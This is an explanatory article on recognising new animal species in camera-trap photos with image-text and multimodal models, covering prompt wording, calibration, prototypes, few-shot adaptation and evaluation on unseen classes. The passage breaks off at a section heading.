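Parashar and colleagues attribute the gap to the captions. LAION-400M's captions contain the scientific names of only 468 of the 810 species in the mixed test, but 98 of the 102 flowers, many of which gardeners know by their Latin names. The presence of names in the captions can't fully explain the gap, though, because they also contain 190 of the 200 scientific names in the CUB bird test, and accuracy with those names was only 6.9%. A name probably has to occur often, and next to pictures of the right bird, before the text network gives it a useful embedding.

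The team should therefore type "okapi" rather than *Okapia johnstoni*. When Parashar and colleagues switched to common names, a smaller OpenCLIP model's accuracy on the 14 mammals in the mixed test rose from 20.0% to 61.4%. Both kinds of name are worth trying for plants.

Ambiguous names need a different fix, which is to add a short description to the prompt. The embedding of "a photo of a bongo" probably lies between the antelope and the drum, so "a photo of a bongo, a striped forest antelope" is safer.

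Some classes have several good names. The same flower appears in web captions as "hellebore", "Christmas rose" or "Lenten rose", and the text embeddings of these names lie fairly far apart even though the pictures look alike. *Constrained Prompt Enhancement for Improving Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Wang and Hu, 2025) gets synonyms from a language model, discards those whose embeddings are outliers, and uses the rest together. On the flowers shown in the paper, all the synonyms together did better than any single one.

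The complete method, which adds written descriptions and cropped regions of the image, raised CLIP's average accuracy on ten datasets from 63.6% to 72.6%. An earlier method that used descriptions and random crops but no synonyms had already reached 70.5%, so the synonyms probably account for no more than about two of the nine points.

### Templates and descriptions

The phrase around the name is the template. Volkov and colleagues tested eight on SigLIP 2 with a further-improved set of class names, and these are some of the results on ImageNet:

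| Template | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| "a origami {name}" | 79.9% |
| "a {name} in a video game" | 80.0% |
| "{name}" | 83.4% |
| "a bad photo of the {name}" | 84.0% |
| "itap of a {name}" ("itap" is web shorthand for "I took a picture") | 84.5% |
| Average of the seven templates with context | 85.0% |

The program averages templates by encoding the class name in each one and taking the mean of the text embeddings. The average beat each template used alone, even though it includes the origami template. Averaging is the obvious default because it needs no extra computation once the program has encoded the names.

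Picking the best template separately for each class could in theory do much better. Volkov and colleagues reached 90.0% accuracy this way, but they used the test labels to choose, which is impossible for a class without labelled pictures. The gain may also be partly spurious. For the class "polecat", the origami template scored 84% and the next best only 52%, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Only 32% of the pictures in that class have a correct label, so the template may have matched the mislabelled ones.

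Unlike most teams, the survey team can use its labelled photographs of the other 39 species to test whether "a night-time camera-trap photo of a {name}" works better than the standard templates, then use whichever works best for the okapi. Recognition of the okapi is still zero-shot, because no okapi photograph influenced the choice.

A language model can also write a description of each class to add to the prompt, such as "an okapi, which has a dark brown body and striped legs". The measured gains are modest. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, descriptions raised the ten-dataset average from 63.6% to 66.3%. When Parashar and colleagues added descriptions to prompts with common names, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9% on the Aves birds but fell from 20.2% to 20.0% on the mixed species. They suspect that captions rarely combine a species name with a list of its features, so the text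 network was trained on few such sentences. The method also depends on the language model having learned about the species, and GPT-4 could not describe *Ponana citrina*, an insect in the mixed test.

### What else is on the list

Accuracy also depends on the other class names the model can choose from. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from 2024, on the same 625 ImageNet pictures with different lists of class names. It picked the right class 99.6% of the time when the list also had three random classes, 90.7% when it had three that another model tended to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had all 1,000 classes.

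It therefore helps to leave out the names of animals that can't appear in the images. Zebras don't live in the Congo rainforest, and removing "zebra" from the three-name list above raises the okapi's score from 88% to 99.97%. More importantly, it prevents every error in which the model would have chosen "zebra". The risk is that the model will mislabel an unexpected animal as one on the list.

### Similar species

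CLIP and its successors do worst on classes that differ in small details. If this is because the mismatches in contrastive training are too easy, harder ones should help. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) tested a version of this idea with artificial "hard negatives", which are mismatches that are difficult to tell from a true match. For a small CLIP model trained on 3 million pairs, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 1.9% on car models and from 1.9% to 3.4% on aircraft, while gains on general tests such as ImageNet were steadier but proportionally smaller. These results fit the explanation, but guessing among the 196 car models gives 0.5% accuracy, so both versions of the model were close to useless on cars. It is also unclear how much of the benefit would remain with a hundred times more training data.

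Colour is another problem, because it is easy to detect and often enough to find the right caption. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that when zero-shot CLIP was given pictures of fruit in unusual colours, it often chose a class that matched the colour but not the fruit. Many camera traps switch to infrared at night and record in black and white, so an okapi's brown coat doesn't help identify it in those pictures.

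### Names that win too often

A model tends to assign some class names to pictures of other classes. Likely causes include how often a name appears in pre-training and awkward wording, such as "tusker". A team can see the pattern by running the model on a large set of unlabelled pictures and adding up the probability that each class receives.

Seol and colleagues turn that sum into a correction. They average the probabilities over the unlabelled pictures, giving less weight to pictures on which the model was undecided, and get a share π_c for each class. They then subtract its logarithm from the score:

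new score = s · cos(v, t_c) − log π_c

This step lowers the scores of classes with a large share relative to those with a small share. On ten datasets, it alone raised the average accuracy of a CLIP model from 64.6% to 68.4%. Adding a second step, which shifts the image embeddings to remove what is typical of the new kind of picture, raised the average to 68.7%. The largest gain was on satellite images, from 50.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy on a set of everyday objects fell from 93.6% to 92.2%.

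Two details weaken the result a little. Seol and colleagues took the 64.6% from an earlier paper, so different prompts may explain part of the improvement. They also used labelled validation images to choose the settings of the second step, which would not be possible for a truly new class.

A more serious problem for the survey is that the correction can't distinguish a name the model picks too often from an animal that really is common. Suppose leopards receive 30% of the total probability and okapis 0.1%. The okapi's score then rises by log(300), or about 5.7, relative to the leopard's. At a scale of 100, that equals 0.057 of similarity, nearly three times the lead that gave the okapi 88% in the example. If 30% of the photographs do show leopards, the correction will relabel a fair number of them as okapis. The correction makes sense when the classes are about equally common in the unlabelled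 pictures, which is almost never true in wildlife surveys.

### Backgrounds and printed words

The image embedding also represents the background, because the loss rewards anything that predicts the caption. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) split the similarity between a picture and a class name into parts from the object, the background and their combination. They argue that contrastive training links an object to a background more strongly the more their co-occurrence exceeds chance. They measure this excess with the pointwise mutual information, log( p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) ), for object x and background z. For example, if 2% of web pictures show the sea but 80% of albatross pictures do, the ratio inside the logarithm is 40. Such a link helps to classify an albatross at sea, but it makes the correct answer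 less likely for an albatross in a forest or a duck on a lawn.

The effect is large on UrbanCars, a test that asks whether a car is an urban or a country model and places the cars in front of different scenes. A CLIP model scored 82.0% when the background and nearby objects matched the type of car, but 37.2% when the background did not, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. On Waterbirds, which pastes land and water birds onto land and water backgrounds, the same model averaged 77.2%, but scored only 50.9% on the worst combination of bird and background.

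Peng and colleagues try to correct this by asking what the model would have answered for the same object somewhere else, which is a counterfactual question. Their program works like this:

1. It computes how much each small patch of the picture contributes to the embedding.
2. It treats patches that match none of the class names as background, and combines them into an embedding of the background alone.
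3. It subtracts part of the background's similarity to each class name from that of the whole picture.
4. It mixes the embedding of the object with those of other backgrounds, scores the mixtures in the same way, and averages the results with those of step 3.

Suppose a camera-trap photograph of an okapi scores 0.27 for "forest elephant" and 0.26 for "okapi", and its background alone scores 0.20 and 0.16. If the program subtracts half of each background score, "forest elephant" drops to 0.17 and "okapi" to 0.18, so the program correctly chooses "okapi".

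On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 50.9% to 82.7% when the other backgrounds came from pictures in the same batch, but only to 67.1% when they came from written descriptions of scenes. On UrbanCars, written descriptions worked best, raising accuracy with shifted backgrounds from 37.2% to 48.0%, which is still no better than guessing. The method helped on both datasets, but because the best version differed, a team without labelled pictures would struggle to choose one. The method also depends on separating the animal from its surroundings. If an okapi covers only a few patches and the program wrongly classifies them as forest, it will subtract the evidence needed to recognize the okapi.

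Camera traps also take thousands of empty pictures when wind moves a branch. The team can run the classifier on these pictures from each camera to check whether the background affects the labels. If "forest elephant" scores highest on most of them, the background favours that label, and the team should be wary of elephant identifications that score only slightly above the next class.

Words inside the picture can mislead the model in a similar way. Web captions often repeat the text on a sign, a package or a book cover, so an image network can reduce its loss by learning to read. A written word then pulls the picture's embedding towards the embedding of that word, whatever else the picture shows. Most camera traps print a strip with the date and site name along the bottom edge. If that strip says "Okapi Reserve, camera 12", the embedding of every photograph may move a little closer to that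 of "okapi", so the team should crop the strip off first.

### Asking a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model writes its answer as text instead of computing a similarity for each class on the list. An image network turns the picture into embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the question and generates the answer one token at a time. Even if the question lists the 40 names, the model may answer "a hoofed mammal" or name an animal that isn't listed. Kisel and colleagues found that between 0.9% and 26.8% of answers were outside the list of 1,000 ImageNet classes, depending on the model. They assigned each of these answers to the class name with the closest text embedding.

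With its answers matched in this way, GPT-4o scored 76.4% on the 625 ImageNet classes studied, compared with 84.1% for SigLIP 2, an image-text model. After people relabelled the pictures, the scores rose to 82.4% and 87.1%, which narrowed SigLIP 2's lead from about eight points to about five. That comparison left out most of the hard-to-label wild animals, which are the ones the survey needs.

*Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas, 2025) tested five kinds of closely related classes. It gave the models a written description of each class, with or without the class name. Both models in the table received all the descriptions at once. o4-mini, a reasoning model, works through intermediate steps before it answers.

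| Classes | GPT-4o, with names | GPT-4o, without | o4-mini, with names | o4-mini, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (200) | 70.5% | 35.0% | 67.2% | 48.5% |
| Dogs (120) | 74.2% | 50.0% | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Cars (196) | 80.1% | 50.5% | 83.2% | 64.3% |
| Aircraft (102) | 77.1% | 27.1% | 77.1% | 40.0% |
| Food (101) | 90.1% | 80.2% | 91.1% | 89.1% |

GPT-4o lost half of its accuracy on birds when the names were missing. A name helps a model only if it has already learned something about that name, so the columns without names better indicate accuracy on a class that was absent from pre-training. Those results are probably still too optimistic, because Atabuzzaman and colleagues had a model write the descriptions from ten photographs of each class. The reasoning model lost less in every row, which suggests that working through a description step by step helps when the name doesn't.

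The scores with names are not especially high either. The OpenCLIP model that Parashar and colleagues tested in 2023 scored 76.3% on the same 200 bird species using only their common names, though with different pictures.

Smaller models may also do poorly with a long list. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, identified only 15.2% of the birds correctly when given all 200 named descriptions at once. It got 53.0% right when Atabuzzaman and colleagues gave it five at a time and compared the winner of each round with four new ones. This method takes 50 questions per photograph for 200 species, or 5 million questions for 100,000 photographs. The survey's 40 species would take only ten questions per photograph.

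*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. On multiple-choice questions about bird pictures, InternVL3, an open model from 2025, was right 99.8% of the time when the options were classes of animal, such as birds and insects, 90.8% when they were genera, and 61.2% when they were species of the same genus. On yes-or-no questions about the species, it scored 62.5%, while guessing would give 50%.

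InternVL3 was also poor at recognising the features it would need to work from a description. Its average accuracy was 71% on bill length, 50% on patterns and 31% on shapes, with only 10% on tail shape. Yu and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They report that recent models have improved more on patterns and lengths than on colours and shapes, but conclude that such models are still inadequate at fine distinctions.

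The wording of the question can also cause errors. Yu and colleagues found that misleading language overrode the evidence in the picture more effectively than changes to the picture did. A team that asks "Is this the okapi the rangers reported?" is likely to get "okapi" as an answer more often than one that asks which of 40 species the photograph shows. Kryklyvets, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MAviS*, guard against a related problem in a benchmark of 1,013 bird species. They leave the bird's name out of 30% of the questions so that a model can't answer from what it has read about the species without looking at the picture.

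Sometimes a model can't name two classes correctly even though its image embeddings distinguish them. Yu and colleagues tested this on aircraft photographed from above. They trained a simple classifier on labelled examples, using only Qwen3-VL's image embeddings, and it got 96.0% right. Qwen3-VL itself got 71.3% on multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of aircraft. For such classes, a few labelled pictures may well help more than any rewording of the name.

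## Teach the model new classes from a few examples

The classifiers in the last section used none of the team's five okapi photographs. The simplest way to use these photographs is to compare each new picture with their prototype, which needs no training.

### Prototypes

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, built a classifier from prototypes alone. If Sₖ is the set of examples of class k, and f(x) is the embedding of picture x, the prototype is

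cₖ = (1 / |Sₖ|) Σ f(x), summed over the pictures x in Sₖ

The program assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest prototype. A softmax turns the distances into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

Snell and colleagues use the squared distance, d(a, b) = |a − b|². Suppose again that an embedding has two numbers, and that three okapi photographs lie at (3, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 4). Their prototype is (4, 3). Suppose the bongo's prototype is (2, 5). A new photograph at (4, 4) has a squared distance of 1 from the okapi prototype and 5 from the bongo prototype, so the okapi gets a probability of 98%. If a class has only one example, its prototype is that picture's embedding.

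Multiplying out the square gives −|f(x)|² + 2cₖ · f(x) − |cₖ|². The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant. This makes a prototype classifier an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come from averaging instead of training. CLIP's zero-shot classifier has almost the same form, with the embedding of "a photo of an okapi" in place of the prototype. Snell and colleagues got clearly better results with squared distance than with cosine similarity, but the two rank the classes identically when all embeddings and prototypes have length 1.

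### Why one picture can be enough

Two photographs of the same okapi can differ in almost every pixel because the light, pose and background change. A network that has learned to recognise leopards in any light and pose is already insensitive to much of this variation, even in photographs of okapis.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, measured how much this helps. They took a ResNet-50 network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on 1,000 other classes, two at a time. Prototypes made from one example per class gave 92.0% accuracy, and prototypes made from five gave 98.6%. This accuracy depended almost entirely on the earlier training. With five examples, an untrained network averaged 56% and raw pixels averaged 66%, where guessing gives 50%. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction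 Across Modalities* (2026) also reports accuracy near chance for random embeddings.

Choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 40, though. If the program had an independent 1.4% chance of mistaking an okapi for each of 39 other species, it would get only 58% of okapis right. With an 8% chance, it would get 4% right. Real errors fall mostly on a few lookalikes, so accuracy would probably be higher than this, but 98.6% on pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on a long list.

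Sorscher and colleagues also made prototypes from class names. They rotated, shifted and scaled a set of word embeddings to fit the image embeddings of the familiar classes, then applied the same transformation to the embeddings of the new classes' names. These prototypes scored 93.4%, slightly higher than prototypes made from one photograph per class, though two or more photographs can do better.

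### When prototypes fail

Sorscher and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the error from the way the embeddings of two classes are arranged. For pictures of class a, with class b as the alternative, the main terms are

SNR = ½ · (δ² + (R_b² / R_a² − 1) / m) / √(1 / (D·m) + o_b / m + o_a)

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The error is the share of a bell curve that lies beyond the SNR, which is 16% at an SNR of 1 and 2.3% at 2. The other symbols are:

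- m, the number of examples of each class.
- R_a² and R_b², the spread of each class, meaning the average squared distance of its pictures from its centre.
- δ², the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a².
- D, the number of directions in which the pictures of class a vary. If rᵢ is the spread in direction i, then D = (Σ rᵢ²)² / Σ rᵢ⁴. Equal spread in ten directions gives D = 10, and a single dominant direction gives a D close to 1.
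- o_a and o_b, the overlap, which is large when the pictures of a class vary along the line that joins the two centres.

For example, okapi and bongo classes might have equal spread, δ² = 0.5, and 2% of each class's variation along the line between them, so each overlap is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Sorscher and colleagues measured a D of about 35 in a trained network. With one example, the sum under the root is 0.0286 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0486, the SNR is 1.13 and the error is 12.8%. With five examples, the sum falls to 0.0177 and the error to 3.0%. The table adds two harder cases. All the numbers except the 35 are illustrative.

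| Case | 1 example | 5 examples | 16 examples | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ² = 0.5, D = 35 | 12.8% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Closer classes: δ² = 0.2, D = 35 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 9.9% | 5.7% |
| Fewer directions: δ² = 0.5, D = 5 | 29.7% | 13.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

More examples help in every row, but they can't remove the error in the last column. That error comes from o_a, the only term under the root that isn't divided by m. Suppose okapis differ from bongos mainly in how dark they are, and okapi pictures also vary in darkness between day and night. Then even with a perfect prototype, the model can mistake a pale okapi for a bongo.

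A class is easier to learn from a few examples when its pictures vary in more directions. If they vary in only one or two, a single example may deviate in the same way as pictures of the other class. When the variation spreads over 35 directions, two pictures usually deviate in unrelated ways, so the distances between pictures are all about the same and the difference between the classes stands out. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, point out that the opposite holds for familiar classes, since a network can separate more of them when each varies in few directions.

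Unequal spread reduces accuracy most when there is only one example. If the bongo's spread is half the okapi's, the top line of the formula becomes 0.5 + (0.5 − 1) / 1 = 0, and the program does no better than guessing on okapi pictures. A single okapi example probably lies far from the centre of such a varied class, so okapi pictures are often nearer to the compact bongo class. With five examples, the correction shrinks from −0.5 to −0.1. Prototypes showed a similar imbalance on two real classes of garden flower, recognising 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos from one example of each.

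The formula assumes the same m for both classes, but the survey has 300 photographs of each familiar species and five of the okapi. Error in the okapi prototype adds about a fifth of the okapi's spread to the average squared distance between the prototype and new okapi photographs. For each familiar species, the error adds about a three-hundredth of that species' spread. Okapi photographs near the boundary with another species will therefore tend to be mislabelled unless the team subtracts the difference from the okapi distances, using the familiar species to estimate the spread. The five photographs should also come from different animals, cameras and nights, because five frames of one passing okapi provide little more information than one.

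The theory simplifies each class to an ellipsoid, but its predictions closely matched the measured errors for the ResNet-50 and for recordings from macaque neurons. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applied the theory to a different problem, generalising to unseen rules that relate pictures, and again found good agreement.

More sophisticated classifiers gain little when examples are scarce. Sorscher and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, did about as well as prototypes with up to roughly eight examples per class and better with more. Both methods did better than copying the label of the nearest stored example when the number of examples was small or moderate.

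### Training on practice tasks

Snell and colleagues did not use a ready-made embedding. They trained their network to produce good prototypes, using many small practice tasks called episodes. For the version with five examples, an episode went like this:

1. Pick 20 seen classes at random.
2. Pick five pictures of each and average their embeddings into prototypes.
3. Classify 15 other pictures of each class with those prototypes.
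4. Adjust the network to make the right answers more probable.

This kind of training is called meta-learning because the network learns how to learn from a few examples. Another well-known method, MAML, trains the network's starting parameters so that a few small adjustments on the new examples produce a good classifier.

On mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of small images from 100 classes, Snell and colleagues tested a model on choosing among five unseen classes. It scored 49.4% with one example per class and 68.2% with five. Finding the nearest examples in an ordinarily trained embedding had scored 28.9% and 49.8%, and differences like these made meta-learning look essential.

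*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that much of the advantage of meta-learning methods came from comparing them with weak baselines. Its baseline trained a network on the seen classes in the usual way, froze it, and then trained a new linear classifier on the few examples of the unseen classes. An earlier paper had reported 51.0% for this approach with five examples. Chen and colleagues got 62.5%, largely because they also trained on cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures, as the meta-learning methods did. They also tested a version that compares embeddings by cosine similarity. All the figures in the table are for five examples per class and five possible answers.

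| Method | mini-ImageNet | Birds | Trained on mini-ImageNet, tested on birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain baseline | 62.5% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Cosine baseline | 66.4% | 79.3% | 62.0% |
| Prototypical networks | 64.2% | 76.4% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 62.7% | 75.8% | 51.3% |
| RelationNet (learns how to compare pictures) | 66.6% | 77.8% | 57.7% |

The last column used a deeper network, so its figures aren't comparable with the others. In that column, the plain baseline beat every meta-learning method. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the practice tasks all coming from one dataset, which gave the methods no practice in adapting to something very different. MAML improved a lot when they let it adjust for longer on the new examples. On the birds, deeper networks shrank most of the differences between methods.

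The survey is closest to the last column, since it moves from web photographs to camera-trap pictures. For such a task, a good general embedding matters more than the training scheme. Sorscher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92, across the networks they tested, between accuracy on ordinary ImageNet classification and accuracy on new classes learned from a few examples.

### Adapting an image-text model

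An image-text model already has a classifier built from the class names, so the examples only have to improve it. The methods differ in what they change.

**Learned prompts.** CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with a short series of vectors, commonly 16, and adjusts them until the examples get the right labels. Both networks stay frozen, so a typical CLIP model needs only about 8,000 numbers trained, and the same vectors can go in front of a new class name. But every training step passes through the text network, and Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that such methods often need more than 200 epochs (passes through the examples). Two later methods try to preserve what the model learned in its original training. KgCoOp penalises prompts whose embeddings move far from those of hand-written ones, and ProGrad removes the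 part of each adjustment that conflicts with the zero-shot predictions.

**Cached examples.** Tip-Adapter stores the embedding vᵢ of each labelled picture and adds its similarity to the new picture v to the score from the class name:

score(c) = s · cos(v, t_c) + α Σ exp(−β(1 − cos(v, vᵢ))), summed over the examples of class c

Suppose the text scores are 27.0 for the bongo and 26.5 for the okapi, with α = 1 and β = 5. Five stored okapi pictures at a similarity of 0.9 add 3.0, and five bongo pictures at 0.8 add 1.8, so the okapi scores higher, at 29.5 to 28.8. This takes no training, though a variant called Tip-Adapter-F does train the stored embeddings. The method uses extra memory and requires choosing α and β. Each class also needs the same number of stored pictures, because 300 bongo pictures at a similarity of 0.8 would add 110 to the bongo's score.

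**Classifiers from a formula.** GDA computes the average embedding of each class and estimates how embeddings vary around those averages, using one estimate for all classes. It gives less weight to directions in which pictures of the same class vary a lot, which reduces the overlap problem that prototypes can't fix. It also needs no training. GDA suits the survey well because the team can estimate the variation from 11,700 photographs of the other 39 species and reuse that estimate for the okapi.

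**Small added modules and low-rank updates.** An adapter is a small network placed after the image network to adjust its embeddings. LoRA instead adjusts the weight grids inside the model. It replaces a grid W with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow grids, and trains only B and A. For a 768-by-768 grid and a width of 4, that means training 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. After training, the program can add BA into W, so classification is no slower than before. Training takes more computation than it does for a cache, since each step runs through the whole model. Accuracy can also peak early in training and then fall.

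**Selected parameters.** Some methods train a small part of the existing model and freeze the rest. Mrabah and colleagues propose one that changes about 0.1% of the parameters at each step, all by the same amount. They found that with one example per class, the computed sizes of the adjustments are very unreliable. For one parameter in ten, the size differed by a factor of 27 or more from the value computed with the full training set. Ranking the parameters by adjustment size was more useful. A third of the top 0.1% were also in the top 0.1% computed with the full set, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. The method still computes adjustments for the whole model, so it saves memory but little computation.

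**Examples in the question.** The team can give a multimodal language model labelled pictures along with the new picture and the question. This changes no parameters, and the team can add a species by adding pictures. But the model has to process the examples with every question. Five pictures of each of 40 species make 200 example pictures per question, or 20 million over the whole survey, unless the provider stores the processed examples and reuses them. Using an image-text model to pick the five most likely species, and showing examples of only those, would reduce the processing. The team should first check that this shortlist includes the okapi whenever the picture shows one.

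The gains from a few examples depend heavily on the kind of image. With one example per class, Mrabah and colleagues' method raised CLIP's average accuracy on 11 datasets from 64.1% to 72.7%. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 73.7% on satellite images and from 67.4% to 84.7% on flowers, but stayed at about 85% on food. With 16 examples per class, the average reached 82.8%.

### What tuning does to the other classes

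Tuning a model on 40 species trains it to separate those 40 from each other. Nothing in the training preserves its ability to recognize other species by name, so a change that helps with bongos and leopards may degrade the embedding of a species the team wants to add by name next year.

To test this, Mrabah and colleagues randomly split each dataset's classes in half, tuned a CLIP model on 16 examples of each class in one half, and measured its accuracy on each half separately. The second column comes from a different experiment, in which every class had one example. All figures are averages over the 11 datasets.

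| Method | 1 example, all classes | 16 examples, seen classes | 16 examples, unseen classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoOp | 67.8% | 85.2% | 69.0% |
| KgCoOp | 67.5% | 79.6% | 72.8% |
| ProGrad | 66.7% | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| LoRA | 70.5% | 87.1% | 35.0% |
| LayerNorm (trains only scaling parameters) | 66.3% | 79.3% | 74.8% |
| SAFT (trains a fixed selection of parameters) | 69.9% | 87.2% | 74.1% |
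| Mrabah and colleagues' method | 72.7% | 88.1% | 75.3% |

LoRA and SAFT differ by 0.1 points on the seen classes and by 39 points on the unseen ones, so a team that tested only the classes it had tuned on would miss the larger difference.

The table doesn't show that LoRA is always this harmful. Mrabah and colleagues ran each competing method with the settings from its official code and did not tune them for each dataset, and a different training length might have preserved accuracy on the unseen classes. ProGrad's 43.9% is also surprising for a method designed to preserve the model's knowledge. The paper's own method got the best results, so an independent comparison would be useful.

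It is also unclear whether any method improved on the original model for unseen classes. The paper lists untuned CLIP at 64.1% on both the seen and unseen halves, which is exactly its average on all classes. That figure was probably copied from the other experiment rather than measured on each half. Untuned CLIP would normally score higher with half as many class names to choose from, so part of the apparent gain from 64.1% to 75.3% may come from the shorter list.

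Testing the halves separately also leaves out one kind of error, in which a seen name wins on a picture of an unseen class. Cached examples can cause it without changing the model at all, since they add to the scores of classes that have examples and add nothing to the rest. (The next section explains how to measure this, and a later one deals with the overconfidence that tuning can cause.)

### Choosing settings without spare pictures

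Most of these methods have settings, such as the number of epochs, the size of each step, or α and β. Teams usually choose them by trying several values on a validation set, a set of labelled pictures kept out of training. A team with only five okapi photographs needs all of them for training, so it can't set any aside for validation.

Published results often hide this problem. If researchers train on five pictures per class but use 100 more to decide when to stop, the method needed all of those labelled pictures, and someone with only five per class shouldn't expect the same accuracy. Mrabah and colleagues note that several of the training-free methods use validation sets to choose their settings. When they ran Tip-Adapter-F with fixed settings and one example per class, it averaged 64.2%, about the same as untuned CLIP.

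When training stops can greatly affect accuracy. When Mrabah and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, LoRA's average accuracy ended 8.0 points below its peak, and that of GaLoRE, another method that limits updates to a low rank, ended 9.6 points below. The two versions of the paper's own method lost only 0.9 and 1.9 points. Researchers can use a large validation set to stop near the peak, but without one they have to guess. LoRA and several other methods often ended up less accurate than untuned CLIP when they used a stopping point chosen on another dataset.

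Holding out one okapi photograph at a time and training on the other four gives five test results, so each photograph changes the measured accuracy by 20 points. That is too coarse to choose between settings whose accuracy differs by two or three points.

The survey team has a better option, because it can choose settings by testing them on the other species, as it could with the prompt templates. It can pretend that the bongo is new, keep five of its 300 photographs as examples, and test on the remaining 295. It can repeat this with ten or so species, drawing five photographs several times for each, and then use the settings that did best on average to add the okapi. Tuning with a few species left out completely would also show how much the settings harm recognition of unseen classes. The test species should include some that resemble others on the list, since settings that work for elephants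 may not work for a striped animal in the dark.

A team that has no classes with many photos to tune the settings on should fix them in advance, ideally at values that have worked unchanged on many datasets, or use prototypes, which have almost no settings. It should choose before looking at the test pictures, because trying ten settings on the test set and reporting the best one uses the test set as a validation set.

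## Measure accuracy on unseen classes

Suppose the survey team tests its program the way most researchers did in the field's early years, with only unseen classes as possible answers. The okapi is the team's only unseen class, so the program has one possible answer and scores 100% whatever it does. With ten unseen classes, the same mistake produces a more believable score, but that score is still a poor guide to how the program will do in the forest.

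### When seen classes are possible answers too

Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, measured how much the shorter list had inflated the accuracy of existing methods. They used the 50 animals, 40 seen and ten unseen, and held back a fifth of the seen-class pictures for testing. They then let each program choose among all 50 names. In the table, ConSE and SynC are newer than the two methods that use attribute classifiers.

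| Method | Unseen animals, ten names | Unseen animals, all 50 names | Seen animals, all 50 names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct attribute prediction | 51.1% | 2.4% | 77.9% |
| Indirect attribute prediction | 56.3% | 1.7% | 76.8% |
| ConSE | 63.7% | 9.5% | 75.9% |
| SynC | 73.4% | 0.4% | 81.0% |

SynC was the best method on the short list and got almost nothing right on the long one. It assigned nearly every picture of an unseen animal to a seen one. On 200 bird species, 50 of them unseen, its accuracy fell from 54.4% to 13.2%, and no other method did better. (The first column is itself too high, because of the overlap with ImageNet.)

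Chao and colleagues attribute this to training, which raises the score for "tiger" on pictures of tigers and lowers it on pictures of the other 39 training animals. Training never includes pictures of unseen animals, on which "tiger" should also score low, so the names of seen animals score too high on everything.

Untuned CLIP has had no special training on the survey's 39 familiar species, so it should be less prone to this bias, but tuning can introduce it. *DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP before and after prompt tuning with CoOp on pictures of cars. The tuned model was worse at telling seen classes from unseen ones and at telling unseen classes from each other.

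### Subtract a constant from the seen classes

Chao and colleagues' correction is to subtract the same number, γ, from the score of every seen class:

label = the class c with the highest f_c(x) − γ · [c is seen]

The bracket is 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. Suppose an okapi photograph scores 0.30 for the seen class "bongo" and 0.27 for the unseen class "okapi". With γ = 0.05, the "bongo" score drops to 0.25 and the program correctly labels the photograph "okapi". But a bongo photograph that scores 0.31 for "bongo" and 0.27 for "okapi" is now also labeled "okapi", which is wrong. With a larger γ, the program recognizes more animals from unseen classes but mislabels more from seen classes.

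Chao and colleagues compare methods across all values of γ by plotting accuracy on seen classes against accuracy on unseen classes. On the animals, the area under this curve, which can range from 0 to 1, was 0.583 for SynC and 0.366 for direct attribute prediction. A two-step alternative, which first classifies a picture as showing a seen or an unseen class, reached an area of at most 0.424 with SynC.

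Apart from how the classes are weighted, the area is also the probability that, given a random picture of a seen class and a random picture of an unseen one, the program does two things. It picks the right name for each picture within its own group, and it favours the seen names more strongly on the seen picture than on the unseen one. The area therefore can't exceed the product of the accuracies within the two groups. For direct attribute prediction, that product is about 0.785 × 0.511 = 0.40, not far above the measured area of 0.366. The comparison is rough because Chao and colleagues retuned the methods in between, but it suggests that most of the fall to 2.4% came from a shared offset, which a constant can remove.

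A constant can't make up for a poor description of the class. The areas were only 0.006 to 0.007 when word embeddings described the classes and all 20,345 unseen ImageNet classes were possible answers. On a smaller set of 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen classes, word embeddings gave 0.04. Replacing the word embeddings with the average embedding of pictures from each class raised the area to 0.08 with one picture per class, 0.20 with ten and 0.25 with a hundred. Ordinary training on all the labelled pictures gave 0.35.

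### The harmonic mean

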